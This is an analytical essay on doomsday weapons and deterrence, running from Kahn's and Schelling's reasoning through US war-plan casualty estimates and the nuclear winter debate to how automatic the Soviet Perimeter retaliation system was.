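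Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, developed the idea of structural risk for cases like these. One of their main illustrations is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

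They complain that analysts who sort dangers into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes. They propose asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Better behaviour by a careless engineer or a malicious user could remove much of the danger. In a structural case, the risk would stay roughly the same, so it may be more useful to ask how conditions became so dangerous than what triggered the disaster. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that in a structural case no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

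The example with three devices fits this description quite well. Replacing one leader with a more peaceful one would not change the figures the successor faced. It fits Shah's version less well, because a government that puts 5 billion people at risk to protect itself has arguably done something wrong, even if its rivals left it no safer choice. A structural explanation also does not exclude other kinds. The 0.2% chance of an accident is still a chance that a machine fails, and somebody has to order the attack that sets the device off. The incentives explain why the device was built.

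### When a rational state would decline the device

The example depends heavily on the device cutting the chance of attack from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the state already had submarines its rival could not find, and these had cut the chance to 0.6%. The device could then lower the risk of attack by only a tenth of a percentage point while adding a 0.2% risk from accidents, and a rational government would refuse it. States are most tempted by such a device when their weapons or leaders might not survive a first strike.

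The example also assumes that the government gives no weight to foreigners. Suppose it rules 200 million people, the ordinary attack would kill 100 million of them and nobody else, and the device, if it went off, would kill all 200 million along with 4.8 billion foreigners. Building the device would cut expected deaths among citizens from 2 million a year to 1.4 million, so it still looks worthwhile if only citizens count. But expected foreign deaths would be 33.6 million a year. A government that valued a foreign life at even a fiftieth of a citizen's would decline to build it, and most governments would probably claim to value foreigners at least that much. A government might still build the device if it cared about the survival of the state itself as well as the number of citizens who died.

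The case also assumes that the rival will understand the threat and respond to it sensibly. Schelling allowed for some probability that a threat fails whatever its size, because the message does not get through or because the threatener has misjudged the rival's wishes. If that probability is 2%, and carrying out the threat would harm the threatener 100 times as much as successful deterrence would benefit it, threatening *certain* retaliation has an expected value of 0.98 − 2, or −1.02, which is worse than making no threat. If a one-in-ten chance of retaliation is just enough to deter, threatening only that has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.2, or 0.78. Schelling concluded that such a state should choose the smallest chance of retaliation that still deters. A doomsday machine instead makes retaliation certain and as destructive as possible.

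His result gives weaker protection than it appears to, though. A state rarely knows exactly what its rival stands to gain or how likely the rival thinks retaliation is, and a state that fears it has underestimated the gain or overestimated the perceived likelihood will want a margin of safety. Schelling's own reasoning also explains why the margin may be too large. An oversized promise is a burden when it works, because the person who made it has to keep it, but an oversized threat adds no burden when it works, because it isn't carried out. The extra harm occurs only if deterrence fails or the weapon goes off by accident, and a government may go for decades without seeing either.

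Building the device could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In the example, the device lowers the owner's annual risk by 1.3 percentage points. If construction created a one-time 10% chance that the rival would attack before the device was ready, the owner would need nearly eight years of operation to make up for it. Secrecy might reduce this danger, but the device cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

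Kahn also had a political reason to think that neither superpower would build a doomsday weapon. He considered both "status quo powers", because the United States already had a great deal to lose and the Soviet Union expected to gain much more without running excessive risks. He was less confident about the future, when a state might be rich enough for advanced weapons and still "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all", as John Wohlstetter quotes him.

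So the model shows only that a state can have good reasons to build a doomsday machine if it feels exposed, cannot afford safer weapons and cares little about the rest of the world. Kahn was confident that the United States would refuse, partly because officials would face the choice openly, as one expensive project that had to survive a searching budget review. But a government can also raise *D* a few hundred warheads at a time, or *q* one standing order at a time, without any single step looking like the purchase of a doomsday machine. In the passages collected by Quotewise, Kahn himself allowed that the West might buy a system capable of killing one or two billion people, provided it would kill that many only if someone used it in a "totally irrational and unrealistic way".

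## Whether the nuclear powers built arsenals that could end civilisation

Kahn thought the West might buy a system capable of killing a billion people, and by 1961 the United States may already have owned one. The US stockpile grew from about 200 weapons in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, by the official count of NNSA, the agency that maintains them. The Soviet Union was six to ten years behind during the build-up, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it held more than 40,700 warheads by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate.

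Warhead counts are a rough guide to destructive power. The total explosive yield of the American arsenal fell steadily from the mid-1960s, and by 1997 the average yield per weapon had dropped from over a megaton to about 0.2 megatons. Today's forces are smaller still, but much more accurate and capable than those of the 1950s.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads assigned to its forces and about 1,020 retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The American figures are about 3,700 and 1,340. Most of the reduction since the Cold War happened in the 1990s. The number of usable warheads in the world is now rising, although the total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Kristensen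 and colleagues calculate that Russia could in theory deploy up to 60% more warheads by loading stored ones onto the missiles and bombers it already has.

### Why the numbers grew

Each side feared that the other would strike first, a reciprocal fear that Schelling had described in 1958. Soviet generals later told interviewers that they had consistently expected an American first strike in a crisis, and had therefore wanted the option of attacking before it came. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) points out that reading the American plans might not have calmed them. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war from 1961, always included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent. Both governments therefore had a reason to want enough weapons for some to survive the other's first strike, and enough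 to destroy the other's weapons on the ground.

Meeting the second requirement took a great many weapons because of how planners chose targets. At full strength, the first version of the plan, SIOP-62, would have sent more than 3,200 weapons, about three per target, to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, according to records that the National Security Archive obtained. One reason, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), was that planners had to be 95% sure of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States.

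The number of warheads a planner needs depends on how certain the destruction of each target must be. Suppose each warhead has a 75% chance of arriving and destroying its target, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Two warheads then destroy the target with probability 1 − 0.25², or about 94%, and three with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Two are therefore enough if the requirement is 90%, but a requirement of 95% takes a third. For a thousand targets, raising the requirement from 90% to 95% adds a thousand warheads.

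The plan also set a severe standard for counting a target as destroyed. It required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked in 1945. The next version, SIOP-63, was supposed to be more restrained, but Burr reports that its planners still assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

Soviet bombers and missiles were targets, so every new Soviet base increased the number of warheads American planners said they needed. The extra warheads gave Soviet generals more reason to fear a first strike, but the United States still couldn't disarm the Soviet Union. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet forces able to strike the United States.

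Mistaken intelligence contributed to the American buildup. In the mid-1950s American analysts predicted hundreds of Soviet heavy bombers that Moscow never built. They then predicted hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States had already committed itself to a large missile force. McNamara admitted in his 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

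The armed services also competed for nuclear weapons because the weapons brought money and prestige. According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), an army general told Congress in the 1950s that the army alone needed 151,000 of them, almost five times the country's peak stockpile. The head of Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear bomber and missile arm, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The army deployed a small nuclear launcher, the Davy Crockett, whose lethal radius was said to exceed its range. Admiral Roy Johnson, who helped run the targeting staff in the early 1960s, thought Strategic Air Command liked overkill because it justified "more forces, for a larger budget".

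So deterrence explains the first few thousand American weapons better than it explains the rest. McNamara's benchmark was 400 delivered weapons, and even several times that number, to allow for losses, is far below 31,255. Norris considers all the force goals arbitrary, and argues that deterrence was a loose enough idea to justify whatever anyone wanted to buy. A model in which one frightened government weighs its risks and picks a force leaves out the generals, contractors and target lists. Rivalry within a country makes its arsenal larger than fear alone would. But the generals and contractors could get what they wanted only because the country was frightened, and none of them had to want a catastrophe either.

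### What the planners knew

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, on loan from RAND to the Pentagon, drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name: if they carried out their plans for general war, how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China? Ellsberg (2009) recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that he expected them to have no answer and hoped to embarrass them. They replied promptly with a graph showing 275 million deaths within hours, rising to 325 million after six months.

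He then asked about the rest of the world. The second answer added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe if the wind blew that way, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby. Fallout from strikes on the submarine pens at Leningrad would have wiped out Finland. In total, American weapons would have killed roughly 600 million people, not counting deaths from Soviet weapons.

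Neither document has turned up in the archives. Historians do have a Joint Chiefs report from June 1961, which gives 108 million Soviet deaths and 104 million Chinese. Burr (2023) contrasts this total of 212 million with Ellsberg's 600 million, but the two figures cover different countries. For the Soviet Union and China alone, Ellsberg's figure is 275 to 325 million. This higher range has some independent support. According to the National Security Archive, the researcher Fred Kaplan, who took notes on navy files before the government reclassified them, put the toll among Russians and Chinese at 285 million. Ellsberg's first graph therefore looks credible, but his figures for the rest of the world depend on his memory of a table that nobody else has published.

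All these numbers are probably too low, because the planners left out fire. They thought its effects were harder to predict than those of blast and fallout, although fire would probably have killed more people than either. Ellsberg thinks a realistic estimate would have been at least a billion deaths, out of a world population of about three billion.

American leaders also had estimates of how many Americans a nuclear war would kill. In 1958 a secret committee that briefed the president each year imagined a Soviet surprise attack in 1961 with 553 weapons. It expected 50 million American deaths, and 196 million deaths in the communist bloc within thirty days of the American counterattack. By 1967, Burr reports, officials estimated that a Soviet first strike the following year could kill 91 million Americans.

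Some of the people responsible were horrified. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council after the 1958 briefing that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and asked for a study of narrower target lists. When he received his first report on SIOP-62, he said it frightened the devil out of him. According to the National Security Archive, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan would strike communist countries even if they had stayed out of the war. It targeted every large Chinese city whether or not China was involved.

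Eisenhower approved the plan anyway. Ellsberg says Eisenhower insisted on a single plan largely to save money, and that no president since has dismantled the system. Later presidents tried to soften the plan. Under McNamara, the planners added options meant to avoid cities, though one insider described the result as five choices for massive retaliation. Nixon asked for limited options in the early 1970s, but none became available until the end of the decade. Ellsberg drank beer in the evenings with the colonels who worked on the plans, and thought them conscientious and patriotic. He found that more frightening than if they had been evil, because he was sure that people much like them were doing the same work in Moscow.

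### Nuclear winter

None of these estimates allowed for the effect of smoke on the climate. Scientists proposed nuclear winter only in 1982 and 1983, about four decades into the nuclear age, as *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) notes. By then the United States' arsenal had already passed its peak, and the Soviet Union's was close to its own.

According to the theory, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send up black soot. If the fires are intense enough, the soot rises above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. There it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and climbs further, so it can stay up for years. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war. By neglecting fire, the planners had therefore overlooked both the people it would kill directly and the people the smoke might starve.

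The theory of nuclear winter was controversial from the start. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of its originators, argued that even a completely successful first strike might ruin the attacker. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, accused him of propaganda and said the uncertainties were too great. Later studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of cold but supported the general idea. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the two camps have hardly changed since. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons design laboratories mostly doubt it.

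The best-known recent estimate is by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the effects on crops, livestock and fisheries. They concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The climate scientist Coupe, who modelled the worst case, told the science magazine Eos that temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years.

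Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given and calculated its effects. Their figure of 150 million tonnes comes from earlier work on a war with about 4,400 warheads, more than Russia and the United States now have deployed between them. Their estimate of 2 billion deaths is also for wars much larger than the one their critics have studied most closely, in which India and Pakistan use a hundred 15-kiloton weapons.

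In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner (2018) and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated that smaller war, modelling the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke before the effect on the climate. In their model most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last, and they judged widespread cooling unlikely. Critics replied that the simulated area, modelled on a suburb of Atlanta, contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm, and that the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city would burn much more fiercely.

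Scientists at Livermore, Teller's old laboratory, published a study of the same war in 2020. Their paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, suggests that both sides could be right about different places. According to ZME Science, in its simulations fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had almost no effect. The result also shows that scientists' findings don't depend entirely on where they work.

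The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee proposed four scenarios for others to model, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own. It assumed that countries would fire about half of their weapons and keep the rest. It had fairly high confidence in climate models but much less in existing accounts of the fires. Nobody knows, for instance, how well modern buildings burn after a blast has turned them into rubble, or how much soot would fall back out of the air as black rain. The committee did not assess radioactive fallout or estimate deaths.

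| | War | Fires and soot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Six wars, from India–Pakistan to US–Russia | Takes 5 to 150 million tonnes in the upper atmosphere as given | Over 2 billion deaths in a large India–Pakistan war, over 5 billion in a US–Russia war |
| Reisner | India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | Simulates fires with little fuel; most soot stays low | Widespread cooling unlikely |
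| *Examining the Climate Effects* | The same war | Varies the fuel | 1 to 1.5°C of cooling from dense cities, almost none from suburbs |
| National Academies | Four scenarios, up to 2,000 warheads | Treats them as the main physical uncertainty | No estimate |

The figure of 5 billion deaths assumes that 150 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. If that much did, a toll of about that size might well follow, but the dispute is mostly about whether it would. Newer work often makes the same assumption. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which predicts extra skin cancers for a century after a war, starts from 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. The Los Alamos result is also hard to extend to a war between the superpowers, who would hit many more places with much larger weapons. A United Nations panel expects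 to report in 2027, but it will be difficult to settle how much soot the fires would send up because nobody can test it by experiment.

If Sagan was right, the superpowers' arsenals shared one property with Kahn's doomsday machine, in that a large enough attack would destroy the attacker whatever the victim did. But this danger could not have deterred anyone before 1982, because nobody knew about it.

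### A bomb that was too big and a weapon that was secret

In 1954 Teller proposed something close to a doomsday weapon to the scientific advisers of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The bomb, code-named SUNDIAL, would have had a yield of 10,000 megatons, more than 600,000 times that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The advisers were sceptical and the United States never built it. Much of the record is still secret, so it isn't clear how seriously officials took the proposal or why it was abandoned.

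SUNDIAL partly supports Kahn's confidence that officials would refuse a doomsday machine offered as a single project. But within seven years of Teller's proposal, the government had a plan, SIOP-62, to use almost four fifths of SUNDIAL's explosive power. By Kaplan's figures, the full force would have delivered about 7,850 megatons, divided among more than 3,000 weapons. Spread over a thousand targets, that power would probably have killed more people than one gigantic explosion, which would waste much of its energy on ground it had already destroyed. Each weapon had a target and a military purpose, and nobody had to approve the total as a way of killing hundreds of millions of people.

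The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the theory of deterrence much less well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

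A secret weapon cannot deter an attack, and Moscow could not reveal this one without admitting that it had broken the treaty, so its leaders must have had other reasons for building it. They may have wanted insurance because they assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a suspicion that resembles the fear behind the nuclear build-up. Commanders may have wanted the weapons for use in a war that had already begun, and the people who ran the programme had jobs and budgets to protect.

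It is uncertain whether the Soviet biological weapons could have killed a large share of humanity. Contagious diseases could have spread far beyond their targets and back into the Soviet Union, but there is no public estimate comparable to those for SIOP-62. Either way, the programme counts against any claim that deterrence is the *only* reason ordinary states build weapons of this kind. It also means a state could give up nuclear deterrence entirely and still own something as dangerous.

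### How close this came to doomsday

Neither superpower built Kahn's doomsday machine. People had to give the orders, although the Soviet Union later built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. There is also no good evidence that either arsenal could have killed everyone. Even 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion of today's population alive.

A doomsday capability is a lower standard, and the two arsenals together probably met it at their peak, even without climate effects. Ellsberg's figure of 600 million deaths would have been about a fifth of humanity in 1961, and it counted only one side's weapons and left out fire. When Ellsberg asked Teller about this in 1982, Teller meant to rebut the idea and said thermonuclear weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the world's population. A quarter was then more than a billion people.

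Today's arsenals are harder to judge. An exchange of 2,000 warheads could certainly destroy the countries involved and kill hundreds of millions of people if many hit cities. Whether it would end civilisation elsewhere depends largely on how those cities burned and how much of the food trade continued. It is reasonable to treat the arsenals as possible doomsday capabilities, though nobody can say with much confidence how likely such an exchange would be to end civilisation.

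Even the lowest official estimate for a full SIOP-62 attack, 212 million deaths in two countries, is enough to support the argument that deterrence can lead ordinary governments to build the means of catastrophe. The planners kept the plan even though they had seen that estimate and did not want the war.

This record gives less support to the stronger claim that governments would *knowingly* build something they expected to end civilisation everywhere, because until 1982 nobody had told them that their arsenals might do so. Their behaviour afterwards is some evidence of what they would have done had they been told earlier. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for several more years, and the deepest cuts came in the 1990s, when the rivalry was over. As recently as 2025, according to Ross, the US Defense Department's assessments of nuclear strikes covered only the immediate effects that matter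 in battle, such as blast and local fallout.

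## How the Soviet Perimeter system worked, and how automatic it was

By the 1970s the Soviet Union expected many of its missiles to survive an American attack and planned to retaliate with them. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) traces this plan to a dispute in the second half of the 1960s, when Soviet missile designers were promoting rival strategies for nuclear war. A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country absorb an attack and then retaliate, which required hardened silos and a command system that would still work amid nuclear explosions. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

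A decapitation strike could defeat this strategy even if most of the missiles survived. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the fullest technical account and a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, points out that Soviet command was so centralised that an attacker who killed the top leaders and destroyed the central command post might have prevented any retaliation. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought the United States was just as exposed, writing that "both sides could be easily decapitated" (Blair, 2014). He added that the main American weapon for such a strike was the Titan II, a very large missile meant to destroy bunkers.

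Soviet officials took the danger seriously. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of the land-based missile forces' control systems, said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. The Pershing II missiles that the United States stationed in Western Europe in the 1980s could not reach most Soviet missiles, so Vitalii Kataev, an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Soviet leaders feared that a Pershing could get there in six minutes. Work on Perimeter had begun before the Pershings arrived, but they gave Moscow a reason to finish it.

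Another worry was that Soviet leaders might be unable to make a decision even if they survived the first few minutes of a war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to push a launch button. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. He did very little after a stroke in 1976. Konstantin Chernenko, who was in power when Perimeter was nearly ready, spent most of his time as leader in hospital.

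### The test of November 1984

Work on Perimeter began in 1974, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman. But Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed a system that was "similar but better" than the American flying command posts and could order missile launches. He may have been describing a stage of the same project.

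The best-documented test took place on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed it from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, the Soviet military's highest body, sent a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a rocket carrying a radio transmitter at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket broadcast the order as it flew within range of missile silos in Kazakhstan, and a large SS-18 missile launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual.

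Beudot says Perimeter entered service in 1985, but Kataev remembered it as operational by the early 1980s. The later date is more plausible because it follows the test, though the command rockets may have been usable before the rest of the system.

### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until someone connected the system by sending what Podvig calls a preliminary command. If the early-warning network raised an alarm, a duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". The command did not launch anything, so they could agree to it on fairly weak evidence. It also gave a reserve command post permission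 to order a launch later, if certain conditions held.

Hoffman describes the same step more simply, as a leader flipping a switch. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The accounts differ on who acted, but they agree that Perimeter was dormant until people at the top turned it on.

Once the system was active, sensors would monitor Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. The witnesses mention ground tremors, flashes of light, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure. These are signs that bombs have already gone off, so a satellite fault could not produce them. When Hines's team asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied only that it was switched off outside a crisis.

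After detecting an attack, the system next tried to contact political and military leaders, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), which summarises a Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped to build Perimeter. By Yarynich's account, if the lines still worked and there were no more signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that somebody with the authority to retaliate was alive.

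If the lines were dead, authority passed to a few officers underground. Hoffman, in an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), says three or four of them were in a buried concrete globe near Moscow. They had a checklist and could launch if the switch was on, they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Beudot places the bunker in the Ural Mountains. There were several backup command centres, so both may be right.

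The officers would launch command rockets rather than fire the nuclear missiles directly. According to *The Structure and Operations*, these rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too. Podvig stresses that this method bypassed every intermediate headquarters, any of which an attack might have destroyed.

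Perimeter used the ordinary Soviet arsenal, with no separate bomb designed to poison the planet. That arsenal was large enough, with 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers carrying more than 6,400 warheads in 1985, according to Beudot.

### Did anyone have to decide?

Perimeter was a form of automated retaliation, since by every account machines would have done much of the work. Accounts differ on whether a person had to make the final choice.

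| Account | Year | What would produce the launch order |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, in Hines and colleagues | 1992 | Sensors alone, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff adviser, in Burr and Savranskaya | 1992 | A person: the military studied automatic triggers, thought them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work |
| Blair | 1993 | Machines, with a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" |
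| Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, in Hines and colleagues | 1993 | A person: he designed an automatic trigger, but it "was never realized" |
| *The Structure and Operations* | 2001 | A person at the central or a reserve command centre |
| Hoffman, in ABC News | 2009 | Officers in the bunker, after planners rejected a fully automatic version |
| Podvig | 2025 | Someone in the chain of command, with an unknown amount of freedom |

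General Korobushin told the Americans that the automatic trigger existed, but Surikov said it had been rejected on Korobushin's advice. By Surikov's account, his own superiors had approved the trigger before Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down. Both interviews survive only as summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes, so a misunderstanding is possible. Korobushin also had a reason to exaggerate. He was answering a question about an American directive on nuclear strategy, and he began by saying that it "would have been futile".

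A document from the time is better evidence than either man's memory. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces a 1985 Central Committee paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department. He complained that officials had not paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could activate in a crisis, which strongly suggests that they had not yet built one. Belyakov's paper dates from around the time Perimeter entered service. It also fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea never won enough support and that the command system never operated this way.

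*The Structure and Operations* describes what may be another automatic version. Leaders would have activated Perimeter after the first signs of an attack. Unless they ordered it to stop within a set time, the command rockets would have launched by themselves. Leaders could have cancelled a false alarm if they were alive and their order got through. The planners rejected this design because it might have been impossible to stop.

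Blair's version is harder to dismiss than the later accounts suggest. He was right that nobody at the silos had to act once the command rockets were flying, and even in 1993 he mentioned a team in the bunker. He seems to have differed from Hoffman mainly over whether that team made a real decision or just operated the equipment. The Independent reported that when he published his claims, other specialists thought them unlikely but not impossible. In a 2007 article by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, he called the system "semi-automatic", which is closer to the later accounts.

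The names cause some of the confusion. Podvig's website uses "Dead Hand" for the fully automatic system that the Soviet Union never built and "Perimeter" for the command rockets. Many other writers use either name for the whole arrangement. RAND, for example, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description would be true even if an officer in a bunker had to decide, because he was not a national leader.

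The human version has fewer independent witnesses than it appears to, because Yarynich was a source for Thompson, Hoffman, the 2001 chapter and Podvig's recent paper. But Belyakov's paper, Surikov and Danilevich support it independently of him. On balance, the evidence is fairly clearly against a fully automatic Perimeter.

### How much the officers could have done

A person in the launch chain is a safeguard only if he might refuse to launch. Hoffman calls the bunker officers "the so-called human firewall" and reports that some people thought soldiers drilled to follow a checklist would launch without hesitating, while others, including Yarynich, thought they would stop to consider. According to Beudot, Yarynich saw the officers as a last chance to say no, and doubted they would see any point in launching if half the globe was already destroyed. Kavka's nation N would face the same doubt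 about retaliating after an attack.

Yarynich knew the system and the people who ran it, but he was guessing about how officers would behave in a war that never happened. His guess is also hard to reconcile with Perimeter's purpose. If the officers were likely to refuse, retaliation was far from guaranteed, and if they were almost certain to obey, they added little safety.

Perimeter also removed other people from the launch process. Beudot reports that during earlier exercises, many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. These calls were an informal check, but the designers considered them a serious weakness. Command rockets solved the problem by firing the missiles without the officers. Even if people still made the final decision, Perimeter left it to three or four of them, who could not call anyone.

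### Whether it restrained Soviet leaders

The people who built Perimeter said it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could turn the system on and wait, instead of launching for fear that he would soon be dead. In Hoffman's account, the leader would reason that others would retaliate for him if the attack was real, and "if it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's witnesses, said the system was meant to cool down hotheads by assuring them of revenge whatever happened.

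Perimeter could make a leader more willing to wait before launching, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the warning is real, and *s* the chance that, if it is real, waiting would make retaliation impossible. Suppose he thinks that failing to retaliate would be exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. He would then prefer to launch at once when *p* × *s* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* being above 1/(1 + *s*). If *s* is 0.8, he would launch on any warning he thought more than about 56% likely to be real. If Perimeter cut *s* to 0.1, he would launch only if he thought the warning more than about 91% likely to be real.

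The benefit is smaller for a leader who is more afraid of a mistaken war, because he would wait in most cases anyway. It is also smaller if Soviet procedures already told him to wait, as Podvig believes they did. He says the General Staff expected to see nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for a launch order, and the leaders could choose not to respond to a single missile. But Korobushin recalled that the military had spent billions of roubles so that it could launch while American missiles were still in the air, and could get an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. If he was right, Soviet leaders were under much more pressure to act quickly, and Perimeter could do more to relieve it.

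Perimeter could relieve that pressure only if Soviet leaders trusted it. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable officials did not believe Soviet forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. He meant the missiles and launchers as well as the communications, so better command rockets would have removed only part of the doubt.

Blair accepted the builders' argument up to a point. In 2009 he told ABC News that by relieving the pressure on leaders Perimeter had "made everyone safer", though he called its continued existence a symptom of grave danger. In 1993 he had put more weight on accidents. He thought that no one could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis, which is when leaders would have switched the system on. If, for example, one warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis and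 cut the lines to the leadership, all three items on the officers' checklist could have been true without any American attack.

The restraint argument is plausible, and it wasn't just an excuse invented afterwards, since the rejected automatic design also allowed for cancelling a false alarm. But most of the people who make the argument either built the system or interviewed those who did. Testing it would require records of how Soviet leaders behaved during real alarms, and Podvig notes that documents on such incidents are almost non-existent for the Soviet side.

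### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character asks the Soviet ambassador why his country kept its doomsday machine secret, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone, and the ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it on Monday. Western readers learned of Perimeter mainly from Blair in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

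Perimeter was secret, so it could not deter Americans who did not know it existed. Hoffman argues that it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who did know about it, rather than to deter the United States. He and others add that Soviet leaders feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they learned of it. These explanations fit together well, because secrecy does not make the system less reassuring to those leaders and may help it last longer.

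Moscow may also have doubted that anyone would believe an announcement about Perimeter. According to Podvig, it never tried to explain to the United States that its command procedures were built around delayed retaliation. When it publicly promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Western governments were very sceptical. After that, it might have expected an announcement about Perimeter to sound like a bluff or preparation for war. Habitual secrecy probably also contributed to its silence.

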